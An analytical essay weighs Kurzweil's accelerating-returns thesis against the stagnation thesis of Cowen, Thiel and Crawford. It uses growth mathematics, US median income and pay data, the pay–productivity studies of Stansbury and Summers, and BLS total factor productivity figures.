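# Has Technological Progress Been Exponential or Stagnant Since the 1970s? Evidence from Household Incomes, Semiconductors and Particle Physics

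## Two readings of technological change since the 1970s

Writers disagree about how the pace of technological progress has changed since about 1970. On one reading, technology is improving exponentially, at a rate that is itself increasing, and will reach a "singularity" some time this century. In this period, technology would speed up its own improvement so much that growth would far exceed any past rate. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of this view. On the other reading, known as the stagnation thesis, progress has been markedly slower since about 1970 than in the century before, with computing as the main exception. Despite the name, its defenders do not claim that progress has stopped.

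The two camps agree on most of the facts. Both accept that chips have improved enormously and that airliners fly no faster than they did fifty years ago. They disagree about which of these facts represents technology as a whole and, less visibly, about what "exponential", "accelerating" and "stagnant" mean. Defining those words mathematically resolves only some of the disagreement.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

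Kurzweil (2001) starts his case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* from a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second each delivered for $1,000 in constant dollars. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on the chart's logarithmic axis, but his points bent upwards because the doubling time for speed per dollar kept shortening. It fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote. His fitted curve rises from a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second per $1,000 in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000.

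Most people know this trend through Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, recounts that Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and lengthened it to two in 1975. The often-quoted figure of eighteen months comes from a separate inference about chip speed. Kurzweil's chart begins long before chips, with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to the integrated circuit, the fifth method of computing in the series. Each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. When one method levels off, another replaces it, and the overall upward trend continues. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*,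 a study of how people argue about the long-run future of AI, describe this pattern as a cascade of S-curves. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but did not think this would threaten the larger trend.

Why should a new method always turn up? Kurzweil's answer is feedback, and he gives a small model of it. Let $V$ be computing power per dollar and $W$ the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that $V$ is proportional to $W$, and that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to $V$, because engineers design computers with computers. Together these give

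$$\frac{dW}{dt} = kW,$$

which is ordinary exponential growth. To get the upward bend he adds a third quantity, the money $N$ that people spend on computation, and lets it grow exponentially as well. The equation becomes $dW/dt = kN(t)W$. Now the growth rate is $kN(t)$, and it rises every year. Kurzweil calls the result a "double exponential". (The closed formula he prints has the square of time in its exponent, which makes a slower curve than his own assumptions imply. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

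Kurzweil's model supports a weaker claim than the law he draws from it. Growth in computing accelerates only because spending, $N$, rises; if $N$ is constant, computing grows at a constant rate. The model also assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know, so problems in chip design never get harder. Kurzweil calls his link between knowledge and computing power conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. That may be true of how useful knowledge is once someone has it, but it doesn't show that new knowledge stays equally easy to find.

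He generalises from computing to a law that he says governs "any evolutionary process", including biological evolution. In every such process, he argues, the products of one stage become the tools of the next. He presents curves for computer memory, communication speeds, DNA sequencing, the number of internet hosts and the shrinking size of devices as further cases of this law. Most of his examples come from information technology, where he says one can measure the law with remarkable precision.

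Kurzweil relies on milestones for the rest of history. The step from the horse-drawn cart to the car took five thousand years, and the step from the car to the Moon landing took less than a century. He found the same acceleration in fifteen lists of turning points in the history of life and technology. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the resulting chart shows only a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. This is a good objection, because such a scale gives the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago as much room as the period from 1,000 to 100 years ago. Anyone who names about as many milestones in each period will find that they cluster towards the present, and someone making a list in 1900 would have found them clustering towards 1900. Using fifteen lists does not remove the problem, because the people who made them all live near the same date.

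Kurzweil derives his dates from the computing curve. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. He considers hardware necessary but not sufficient, so he allows time to develop the software. His best-known forecasts are that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which he calls the Singularity. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965, when he wrote that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".

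In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Kurzweil uses the word more loosely, saying that growth rates will become extraordinarily large but stay finite. Others use it in different ways, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories. They also recall the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction. By 1909 he expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 or sooner.

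### The stagnation thesis

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, denies that technological progress has been exponential. In *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), he compares his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, the first computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent over those years. For his own 52 years, Nordmann lists the information age, the contraceptive pill and a Moon landing that led to little.

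His second argument is that Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it, so its success is no reason to expect the same growth in fields without such a plan. His example is the "lab on a chip", a device that gets many more measurements from one drop of blood. Even if the number of measurements doubles on schedule, diagnosis will not improve at the same rate, because doctors need advances in pathology and physiology before they can use the data.

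The comparison of two lifetimes is much weaker evidence. Readers replied to the article with long lists of changes since the 1950s, from pacemakers and satellites to container shipping, and Nordmann's method has no way to weigh the importance of a pacemaker against that of a telephone.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, brought the stagnation thesis to a wider public in 2011. In *The End of the Future*, he points out that travel speed rose for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to jets, then fell when Concorde, the supersonic airliner, left service in 2003. He blames the high cost of fuel, which he attributes to a failure of energy technology. Oil cost more in real terms in 2011 than in the crisis of 1979–80, and nuclear power had never become cheap. In a passage that Pollack (2011) reproduces in *Whither Hence?*, Thiel contrasts the speedup in information technology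 with a slowdown everywhere else. He later summarized this as progress in the world of "bits" but not in the world of "atoms".

Jason Crawford's version of the stagnation argument deserves the most attention, because he began as a doubter and has explained what changed his mind. In *Technological stagnation*, an essay on his site The Roots of Progress, Crawford (2021) describes the arguments that did not persuade him at first. In one, people imagine a room without its screens and ask how they would know that the year is not 1973. Crawford thought that this tested people's intuitions, and that progress might be happening in factories and hospitals, where few people look. He also suspected that leaving out screens guaranteed the result, since every technology eventually levels off while inventors move on to a new frontier, and whatever remains without that frontier will always look stagnant.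 Nor did he see any reason to value advances in physical technology above advances in information technology.

A timeline of major inventions persuaded him. He sorted the inventions into six fields (manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, medicine, and information) and looked at when each field had fundamentally changed. Up to the mid-1800s, mechanisation and the steam engine transformed manufacturing, energy and transport and began to change farming. Between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, chemistry, electricity and the germ theory of disease transformed all six fields. Since about 1970, he finds a revolution only in information. Container shipping and genetic engineering come closest in other fields, but he judges that neither has gone far enough. He describes the change as a fall from five simultaneous technological revolutions to one.

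This answers his own suspicion about the moving frontier. If inventors had only shifted their attention, earlier periods should also show one active field and five inactive ones, and they don't. Computing could still be as important as its admirers think.

The count is very rough, as Crawford admits. It counts computing only once, however deep the change, and computers now help run the machinery in the other five fields. Crawford replies that earlier revolutions had such side effects too. A more obvious flaw is that the 2021 essay compares about a hundred years with fifty. Crawford corrects this in a later chapter for The Roots of Progress, which compares 1975–2025 with 1875–1925. The earlier half-century had its own information revolution in the telephone and radio, as well as electric power, the internal combustion engine, the first synthetic plastics and fertilisers, and the germ theory.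 The result still holds when the periods are equal in length.

Crawford adds a list of technologies that stalled, including nuclear power. People in the 1950s expected it to dominate, but it supplied under 20 percent of US electricity when he wrote in 2021. One objection is that such a list depends as much on what people expected as on how technology progressed. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) similarly argues that small recombined advances often add up to a transformation that nobody would have put on a list of breakthroughs.

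Much of this writing draws on the economists Tyler Cowen, who argues from household incomes in his book *The Great Stagnation*, and Robert Gordon, who argues from the history of American productivity.

### Ricón's objection

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, thinks the phrase "great stagnation" does harm. In *No great technological stagnation* (2016), he collected charts of how particular technologies improve and found no general slowdown. The top speed of military aircraft had flattened, but the speeds of trains and cars had not. His later essay *The Great Stagnation* adds that batteries and solar panels have kept to their trends and that single-cell sequencing has started a new one. He argues that the word "great" pushes people to look for one cause and to assume that everything slowed at once, when there was no date at which technology slowed across the board.

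He grants that growth in output and productivity fell, but denies that a slowdown in research must be the cause. Institutions may have worsened, birth rates may matter, or the link between research and the rest of the economy may have broken while research itself went well. He would rather ask why a particular technology is missing. Engineers had flying-car prototypes in 1949, but nobody commutes in one because of problems with weight, noise, runways and regulation, which have little to do with cancer research.

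Ricón and Crawford disagree less than their titles suggest. Ricón charts how fast existing technologies improve, while Crawford counts new kinds of technology. Existing technologies could all keep improving at the same pace while fewer new kinds appear, and Ricón acknowledges that his charts cannot rule this out. They still disagree about whether anyone can count breakthroughs in a way that two people would agree on. Ricón doubts it, and the scarcity of agreed lists supports his doubt.

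### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose that some index of technology stands at $A_0 = 100$ in 1970, and let $t$ be the number of years since.

Linear growth adds the same amount $b$ each year:

$$A(t) = A_0 + bt$$

Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year. With $g$ as the yearly rate,

$$A(t) = A_0(1+g)^t,$$

and the doubling time never changes. It is 35 years at 2 percent and 87 years at 0.8 percent.

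In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises in step with the level, so that when the index has doubled, its growth rate has doubled too. If the rate starts at $g_0$,

$$A(t) = \frac{A_0}{1 - g_0 t}.$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t = 1/g_0$, where the formula becomes infinite and has a singularity in the mathematical sense. With a starting rate of 2 percent, the singularity falls 50 years after the start, in 2020. Some economists fit a curve of this family to the world economy over thousands of years.

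| Year | Linear, 2 points a year | Exponential, 0.8% | Exponential, 2% | Hyperbolic, from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1980 | 120 | 108 | 122 | 125 |
| 1995 | 150 | 122 | 164 | 200 |
| 2010 | 180 | 138 | 221 | 500 |
| 2020 | 200 | 149 | 269 | infinite |
| 2025 | 210 | 155 | 297 | no value |

After ten years, the linear path is at 120, the 2 percent path at 122 and the hyperbolic path at 125. With ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell them apart, even though the hyperbolic path reaches infinity forty years later. A decade of data therefore provides very little evidence about the shape of a curve, whichever side cites it.

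The word "acceleration" causes most of the confusion. The 2 percent path gains 2 points in its first year and almost 6 in its last, so it accelerates when measured in points, but its growth rate is constant. A constant exponential counts as steady growth here, and it never reaches a singularity, which would require the growth rate itself to rise. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends heavily on the upward bend in his chart, and the straight line usually drawn for Moore's law would not support it in the same way. His double exponential lies between the exponential and the hyperbola because its growth rate rises without limit but its value stays finite at every date.

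"Stagnation" misleads in the other direction. Writers who use the word mostly mean something like a slowdown from 2 percent annual growth to 0.8 percent. Growth at 0.8 percent is still exponential, and adds slightly more points each year than the year before. But after 55 years, an index that started at 100 stands at 155 instead of 297, or about half of what it would have been. A series can therefore be both exponential and stagnant, so showing that growth has been exponential doesn't settle which reading is right. The useful question for any series is whether its percentage growth rate has risen, held steady or fallen.

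Progress can be measured in percentages or in absolute numbers. If child mortality started at 200 deaths per thousand, Nordmann's 80 percent fall would save 160 children in every thousand. Another 80 percent fall would save only 32, a fifth as many, though the percentage is the same. Neither measure is wrong, but someone who measures medicine by lives saved and computing by percentages will almost automatically find a slowdown in medicine.

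### What incomes, chips and particle physics can each show

Household income is evidence of how much ordinary people have benefited from technological change. Half of households earn more than the median and half earn less, so a gain that goes only to the very rich leaves the median unchanged. To compare years, statisticians divide money income by a deflator, a price index that adjusts for changes in purchasing power. If income triples while prices double, real income rises by 50 percent. If prices rise to two and a half times their earlier level under a different deflator, the same income growth is a real gain of only 20 percent. Thiel infers weak technological progress from weak income growth in a passage quoted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, though he allows that other factors may interfere. Those factors can have a large effect, since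 median income also depends on household size and on how employers and workers divide what they produce.

Productivity figures leave that division out. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for, and economists use its growth as a rough gauge of technology:

$$g_{TFP} = g_Y - \alpha g_K - (1-\alpha) g_L$$

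Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and hours worked, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. If output and capital both grow by 3 percent, hours grow by 1 percent and $\alpha$ is 0.3, then labour productivity grows by 2 percent and TFP by 1.4 percent. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes the effects of changes in management and regulation, and any errors in the other numbers.

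Chips provide unusually good measurements of one technology's performance. Doubling every two years is growth of 41 percent a year, which over 55 years multiplies the starting value by about 190 million, while the 2 percent index above grows by a factor of three. But transistor counts do not measure what people get from them. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* quotes a debate in which Thiel remarked that people were using a phone with the computing power of the Apollo missions to throw angry birds at pigs.

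Particle physics offers evidence about the depth of basic knowledge. Physicists put together the Standard Model, their theory of the known elementary particles and three of the four forces, by the mid-1970s, about when the slowdown began according to the stagnation thesis. The electrical industry grew out of the physics of an earlier century, so a pause in fundamental discovery might slow technological progress, perhaps decades later. It might have no such effect if the remaining discoveries concern conditions that exist only inside accelerators. Some critics, including The Scholar's Stage in *Has Technological Progress Stalled*, think Thiel is not pessimistic enough about science. Growth formulas are of little help here because discoveries come in no standard size. One can only ask what each discovery changed in the theory and how much effort it took.

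## What happened to the median household's income

In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Tyler Cowen bases much of his argument on the income of the median American family, which grew quickly between 1945 and 1973 and much more slowly afterwards. David Henderson, reviewing the book for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes Cowen's estimate that the median family would have been earning over $90,000 by the time the book came out if the earlier pace had continued.

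Cowen's explanation is that the United States had already picked its "low-hanging fruit", the gains that a country can make easily but only once. Until the end of the nineteenth century, land was cheap. A series of technological breakthroughs then drove growth for decades. Schools also took in large numbers of clever children who would otherwise have had little education. In 1900, only 6.4 percent of Americans of high-school age graduated. The share peaked at 80 percent in the late 1960s and had slipped to about 74 percent when Cowen wrote.

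Cowen's direct evidence on technology is thin. He uses a count by the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who divided the number of innovations each year by the population and found that the ratio peaked in 1873. Henderson replies that the ratio fell by about 60 percent while world population quadrupled, so the yearly number of innovations rose by about 60 percent. Since everyone can use the same invention, he sees no reason to divide by population. He is right if the aim is to measure how fast technology improves, although the ratio may still be a rough guide to how many people it takes to produce an invention. Henderson also doubts that land matters much, because rents made up 6 to 8 percent of national income in the early 1900s and only 2.2 percent in 2009. He finds the argument about schooling more persuasive, but more schooling is not better technology. So even on Cowen's own account, technology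 is only part of the reason income growth slowed.

### Median income before and after 1973

The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) puts the median household's income at $87,460 in 2025, the highest on record. ConsumerAffairs (2026), summarising the same release, reports that median income after inflation rose 2.6 percent from the year before and about 56 percent since the series began in 1967. The long-run increase is about 0.8 percent a year, the same rate as the slower exponential in the table above. Household income at the 90th percentile, which one household in ten exceeds, rose about 121 percent over the same years, or 1.4 percent a year. Income at the 10th percentile rose about as much as the median.

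The median did not rise steadily. According to the Cato Institute (2025), the data in 2014 showed essentially no improvement since 2000. CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025* (2026) reports that the median then rose by 19 percent between 2013 and 2019, but by only about 2.5 percent between 2019 and 2025. Those are annual rates of 2.9 and 0.4 percent. Nobody thinks American technology improved seven times as fast in the first period as in the second. Inflation was very low and unemployment was falling in the years before 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Incomes hit a record high, but Americans still feel squeezed by inflation* (2026). The years after brought a pandemic and a surge in prices. Over spans this short, the median mostly follows recessions and recoveries, so only changes over several decades can have much to do with technology.

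For years before 1967, one has to use family income instead of household income. *Real Median Family Income in the United States*, a Census series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, rises from $41,880 in 1953 to $51,920 in 1962 in 2025 dollars, or 2.4 percent a year. According to a blog post, *Median family income over the past 70 years* (2026), median family income in 2024 dollars rose by 28.8 percent from 1955 to 1964 and by 22.5 percent from 1965 to 1974, then by only 4.5 percent from 1975 to 1984.

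The White House (2015) similarly estimated that median incomes grew 110 percent between 1948 and 1973, or 3 percent a year, and 17 percent over the next forty years, or 0.4 percent a year. These figures are not exact, since an article for the OECD that makes the same argument gives 98 percent for the earlier period. The later figure also excludes the 19 percent rise that began just afterwards. Adding Census growth since 2013 brings it to about 43 percent over 52 years, or 0.7 percent a year, though this is a rough calculation because the two series differ. Income doubles in 24 years at 3 percent a year and in about a century at 0.7 percent.

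### How definitions change the growth rate

The Census Bureau publishes median incomes for households, families and individual people, and they have grown at different rates. The Cato Institute gives the increases between 1967 and 2024:

| Median income | Growth, 1967–2024 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 53% | 0.75% |
| People | 71% | 0.95% |
| Families | 74% | 0.98% |
| Families, using a different price index | 88% | 1.1% |

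A household can be one person living alone. The Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Median Family Income* follows the Census survey in defining a family as at least two people who live together and are related by birth, marriage or adoption. The difference matters because living arrangements change. If a childless couple who each earn $50,000 divorce, one household with an income of $100,000 becomes two with $50,000 each, and household income looks lower even though neither person earns less. The family series avoids this problem by excluding people who live alone, but the people who still live in families are not a random sample.

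Incomes in narrower groups grew even faster. The median income of married couples with children at home was $143,400 in 2024, almost 80 percent more than in 1974, according to *Median Family Income for Married Couples With Children* (2026). The post acknowledges that people who marry and have children differ from those who don't. It also addresses the objection that these families simply have more earners now, noting that the median family of this kind already had two by the late 1970s. Extra work matters more for other groups. In *Wage Stagnation*, a long research review on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander finds that women's incomes rose almost as fast as productivity, which he attributes to better career prospects for women. If he is right, part of the growth in personal income came from changes in who does which job and would have happened without any new technology.

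*A "Second Opinion" on the Economic Health of the American Middle Class* (Burkhauser, Larrimore and Simon, 2012) shows that two common choices greatly reduce the measured growth of middle-class income: counting tax units (the people who appear on one tax return) instead of households, and ignoring how many people share the income.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can matter. A couple with two young children earns $60,000. Thirty years later, a different couple earns $66,000, adjusted for inflation, and lives with one adult daughter, who earns $12,000 and files her own tax return.

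- The income of the household has risen from $60,000 to $78,000, or by 30 percent.
- The one tax unit has become two, with an average income of $39,000, so income per tax unit has fallen by 35 percent.
- To adjust for size, economists often divide household income by the square root of the number of people, because two people who share a kitchen need less than twice the income of one. The adjusted figure goes from $60,000/√4 = $30,000 to $78,000/√3 = $45,000, a rise of 50 percent.

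All three results describe the same people. The tax-unit figure is the least useful guide to living standards, because it treats the daughter as if she had only $12,000 to live on.

Measured income growth also depends on how taxes and benefits are counted. The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* explains that its main figures count money income before tax. They include cash benefits such as Social Security pensions but leave out food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Is the Decline of the Middle Class Greatly Exaggerated* (2020) cites a study by Looney, Larrimore and Splinter that found middle-class income had grown since 1979 by 39 percent before tax and by 57 percent after taxes and benefits.

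The after-tax figure is a better measure of how well people live, but it is less useful for judging technology because Congress can raise it by cutting taxes. Median after-tax income was higher in 2020 and 2021 than in 2025, for example, because the government sent stimulus payments during the pandemic.

Employers' spending on health insurance is part of what workers earn, but it does not appear in money income. Alexander estimates how much of the gap between income and productivity it could explain. In the dollars of the time he was writing, the median household earned about $48,000 in 1973 and $59,000 at the end of his period. If its income had grown as fast as productivity, it would have earned at least $82,000, so the gap is at least $23,000. Employers pay about $6,000 for an individual policy and $14,000 for a family one, but many workers get no such insurance, so he takes $6,000 per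 worker as a generous average. That is about a quarter of the smallest estimate of the gap and less than a tenth of the largest. Economics21's *What Has Happened to the Incomes of the Middle Class and Poor* also finds a small effect. Median income before taxes and benefits rose by 20 to 23 percent from 1979 to 2007, depending on whether the insurance is counted.

Finally, there is the deflator. The Census Bureau uses a chained consumer price index from 2000 onwards and an older type of consumer index for earlier years. A chained index keeps updating the basket of goods, so it allows for people who switch to chicken when beef gets expensive, and it usually shows less inflation. The price index for personal consumption expenditures, or PCE index, is chained for the whole period. Using it raises the growth of family income since 1967 from 74 to 88 percent. (Whether any of these indexes captures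 new and better products is a separate problem.)

Even by the most favourable figure in the table, family income grew 1.1 percent a year, well under half the rate of the 1950s and 1960s. That figure also includes six good years before 1973. A fair comparison would make the same adjustments to the earlier decades, which might raise their growth too. The later growth looks poor or modest depending on the definitions used, but it is still slower than before.

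### From productivity to the median worker's pay

How much of the slowdown is technological is harder to say, because several things happen between an improvement in technology and the pay of the median worker. For hourly pay, one can write them as a chain of factors:

$$w_{\text{median}} = y \times s \times \frac{P_{\text{output}}}{P_{\text{consumer}}} \times \frac{w_{\text{median}}}{w_{\text{mean}}}$$

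Here $y$ is labour productivity and $s$ is labour's share, the part of output that goes to workers instead of the owners of capital. The formula includes the ratio of prices because workers produce one set of goods and buy another. If the prices of what consumers buy rise faster than the prices of what firms make, pay buys less than productivity would suggest. The last factor measures inequality among workers and falls when high earners' pay grows faster than other workers' pay. A household's income also depends on how many hours its members work, and on their benefits and investments.

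Suppose that productivity is 100, labour's share is 0.65, the median worker earns 0.8 times the mean, and the two sets of prices move together. Median pay is then 52. If productivity rises by 20 percent while labour's share falls to 0.62 and the median falls to 0.72 of the mean, median pay rises only 3 percent, to 53.6, even though technology may have improved substantially.

Stansbury and Summers (2017) find in *Productivity and Pay* that output per hour in the United States rose by 75 percent between 1973 and 2016, while the median worker's hourly compensation, including benefits such as health insurance, rose by 11 percent. In a VoxEU column, they cite earlier work by Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel, who found that productivity and the pay of ordinary workers grew at the same rate from 1948 to 1973. Family incomes fit this picture. The mean in FRED's *Real Mean Family Income in the United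 States* was 11 percent above the median in 1953 and 12 percent above it in 1962, so inequality on this measure barely changed.

The table shows Stansbury and Summers' growth rates, in percent per year, for each part of the chain except prices. Subtracting the growth of inequality from the sum of the other two rates gives the last column.

| Period | Productivity | Labour's share | Mean pay relative to median | Left for median hourly pay |
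|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 2.58 | 0.10 | no data | |
| 1973–1996 | 1.16 | −0.26 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 1996–2003 | 2.33 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 2.26 |
| 2003–2014 | 1.15 | −0.34 | 0.92 | −0.11 |

Inequality among workers held down median pay more than did the fall in labour's share of income, which came mostly after 2000. Productivity grew at nearly its old rate for seven years around the turn of the century, which made rapid growth in median pay possible too.

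Writers with different politics find very different gaps because they chart different measures. *Workers’ Compensation*, Sherk's (2016) report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, finds that since 1973 the productivity of the average private-sector worker has risen by 81 percent and average pay by 78 percent, which leaves hardly any gap. But high earners pull average pay up. The price index also matters. Stansbury and Summers note that median compensation rises by about 26 percent with the PCE index, instead of about 12. They think a producer price index is right for studying how firms divide their revenue and a consumer index for studying how workers live. This seems sensible, and it means that Sherk's figures can be correct without showing that the median worker did well.

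### How much of the slowdown could be distribution

Henderson's main objection draws on Cowen's own graph, which shows that median family income would have grown much faster if it had kept up with GDP per head. Henderson argues that a shortage of cheap land, inventions and untapped talent should have held back both, yet GDP per head did relatively well after 1973. Any explanation of the median's slow growth must therefore be something that had little effect on GDP per head. A post on Econlib (2011) goes further and concludes that the two measures together make the Great Stagnation look like a "Great Redistribution". Its author suspects that immigration and changes in families and marriage contributed, and thinks that faster innovation may have too.

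Henderson has shown that the median exaggerates any technological slowdown. GDP per head is also an imperfect measure of technology, because it rises when more people go out to work. Alexander notes that women began joining the workforce much faster around 1973, which would have supported GDP per head even as growth in output per hour slowed from 2.58 to 1.16 percent a year, as the table above shows.

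It matters, then, whether productivity still affects the median worker's pay at all. If the link had broken in 1973, slow pay growth would reveal nothing about technology. Stansbury and Summers test this with a regression, a statistical estimate of how two things move together:

$$\Delta \log w_t = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \log y_t + \gamma u_t + \delta u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The left side is the growth of pay in year $t$, $\Delta \log y_t$ is the growth of productivity, $u$ is unemployment, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of pay growth left unexplained. They average the data over three years to smooth out noise. If $\beta$ is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth goes with an extra point of pay growth, and if $\beta$ is 0, it goes with no extra pay growth.

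For median compensation since 1973, $\beta$ is between about 0.7 and 1. Stansbury and Summers conclude that productivity growth kept pushing the median worker's pay up while other factors pushed it down. $\beta$ is lower, between 0.4 and 0.7, for production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80 percent of the private workforce. For wages at the 10th percentile, they cannot distinguish it from zero. Average pay follows productivity closely in Canada but only loosely in France and Japan.

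The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank where Bivens and Mishel worked, objects in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* that small changes in how the equation treats unemployment substantially weaken some of the results. A more basic limit is that the method relies on ups and downs over a few years, when pay and productivity may move together for reasons that have little to do with invention. It therefore cannot show directly what several decades of faster technological progress would have done for the median worker. Still, the good years around 2000 are hard to explain if the link between pay and productivity had broken.

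From their estimates, Stansbury and Summers roughly calculate in their VoxEU column that median pay in 2016 would have been about 33 percent higher if inequality between the mean and the median had stayed at its 1973 level and mean pay had been what it actually was. Keeping labour's share constant would have added 4 to 8 percent. If productivity had grown as fast after 1973 as it did from 1949 to 1973, median pay would have been about 41 percent higher.

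The two effects of distribution multiply to between 38 and 44 percent, so on these estimates distribution and slower productivity growth held back median hourly pay about equally. However, the 41 percent figure for productivity depends on the estimate of how much extra productivity reaches workers. If all of it did, the growth rates in the table would imply a gain of about 70 percent, and distribution would account for about two-fifths of the total. A reasonable range for distribution's share of the lost growth in median hourly pay is therefore two-fifths to a half, leaving aside the gap between consumer and producer prices. The White House gave productivity more weight in its account of household incomes, naming the productivity slowdown as the first and largest of three causes, ahead of inequality and falling participation in the workforce. PBS reported that the President's economists calculated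 that a typical household's income would have nearly doubled if the earlier trends in all three had continued.

This division treats technology and distribution as separate, but technology may have affected distribution. Many economists think that computers raised the pay of skilled workers, or that automation shifted income from workers to the owners of machines. Others attribute rising inequality to weaker unions, foreign competition or the market power of large firms. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that technology raised the demand for skill at a roughly constant pace while the growth of schooling slowed, so educated workers became scarcer relative to demand and better paid. If they are right, the slowdown in schooling (the exhaustion of Cowen's third fruit) held back the median income partly by increasing inequality.

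Stansbury and Summers argue that if technological progress were the main cause of inequality, the gap between productivity and median pay should widen fastest when productivity grows fastest. They find little sign of this. Between 1996 and 2003, labour's share rose and inequality grew more slowly than in the periods before and after. They admit that the test would miss effects that take many years to appear. It would also miss technology that changes who gets paid without raising output much. But if new technology did cause most of the inequality, slow growth at the median would result from technological change and should not be counted as evidence of technological stagnation.

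## Productivity growth since 1973

If changes in income distribution explain two-fifths to a half of the slowdown in the median worker's pay growth after 1973, slower productivity growth has to explain the rest. How much of the productivity slowdown reflects technology depends partly on what is included in total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the part of output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain.

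### How economists compute TFP

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, because the workers themselves are more skilled, or because firms get more out of the same equipment and the same workers. Growth accounting separates the three:

$$g_{Y/H} = \alpha\, g_{K/H} + (1-\alpha)\, g_Q + g_{TFP}$$

This is the earlier formula for TFP, rewritten per hour worked ($H$) and with one new term, $g_Q$, which is the growth of "labour composition". Statisticians build this index of the workforce's skills from workers' age, education and sex, giving more weight to groups that earn more.

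The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6 percent in 2025 and hours grew 0.4 percent, so output per hour grew 2.2 percent. Capital per hour grew 2.3 percent, which contributed 0.9 percentage points at a capital share of about 0.4. Labour composition improved by 0.6 percent, which contributed another 0.4 points at a labour share of 0.6. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the remainder, which is 0.9 percent using these rounded figures and 0.8 percent in the official calculation, which uses unrounded ones.

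Much besides technology ends up in it. The Bureau lists economies of scale, efficiency improvements and the reallocation of resources, and the San Francisco Fed's *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* adds the benefits of public infrastructure. If a badly run factory closes and a well-run one takes on its workers and machines, TFP rises although nobody has invented anything. Boppart and Li (2021), in *Productivity Slowdown*, include differences between firms in how far they can raise prices above costs, as well as errors in measuring output. (How much the statistics miss is a dispute of its own.)

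Over short periods, changes in demand affect total factor productivity (TFP) the most. Suppose a factory's orders fall by 10 percent and the owner keeps all the machines and staff. Output drops by 10 percent and measured inputs stay the same, so TFP drops by 10 percent, though everyone still knows how to make the product. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, publishes a series that corrects for this by estimating how hard people work and how many hours a week machines run.

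TFP can also understate technological progress because the Bureau counts software and research as capital. Together with films, books and other "intellectual property products", they contributed 1.6 percentage points of capital's 2.7% growth in 2024. Part of the gain from a better program is therefore counted as growth in capital rather than in TFP, so it helps to look at output per hour alongside TFP.

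### Slowdown, revival and second slowdown

The table shows growth in percent per year, with the contributions of capital and skills in percentage points. Figures up to 2018 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, and those in the last row come from the Bureau's 2026 release. The first two rows are averages of figures for shorter periods, and the capital and skills contributions in the last row are estimates that assume a capital share of 0.4.

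| Period | Output per hour | From capital per hour | From workers' skills | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1973–1997 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 2005–2018 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Annual growth in output per hour and in TFP each fell by 1.4 percentage points after 1973. Firms kept adding capital per hour at nearly the old rate, but it raised output much less. The slowdown was worst in the first years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs*, capital and labour together grew 2.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1981, barely slower than in the 1960s. Output growth fell by almost half, to 2.5 percent a year, so TFP did not grow over those eight years.

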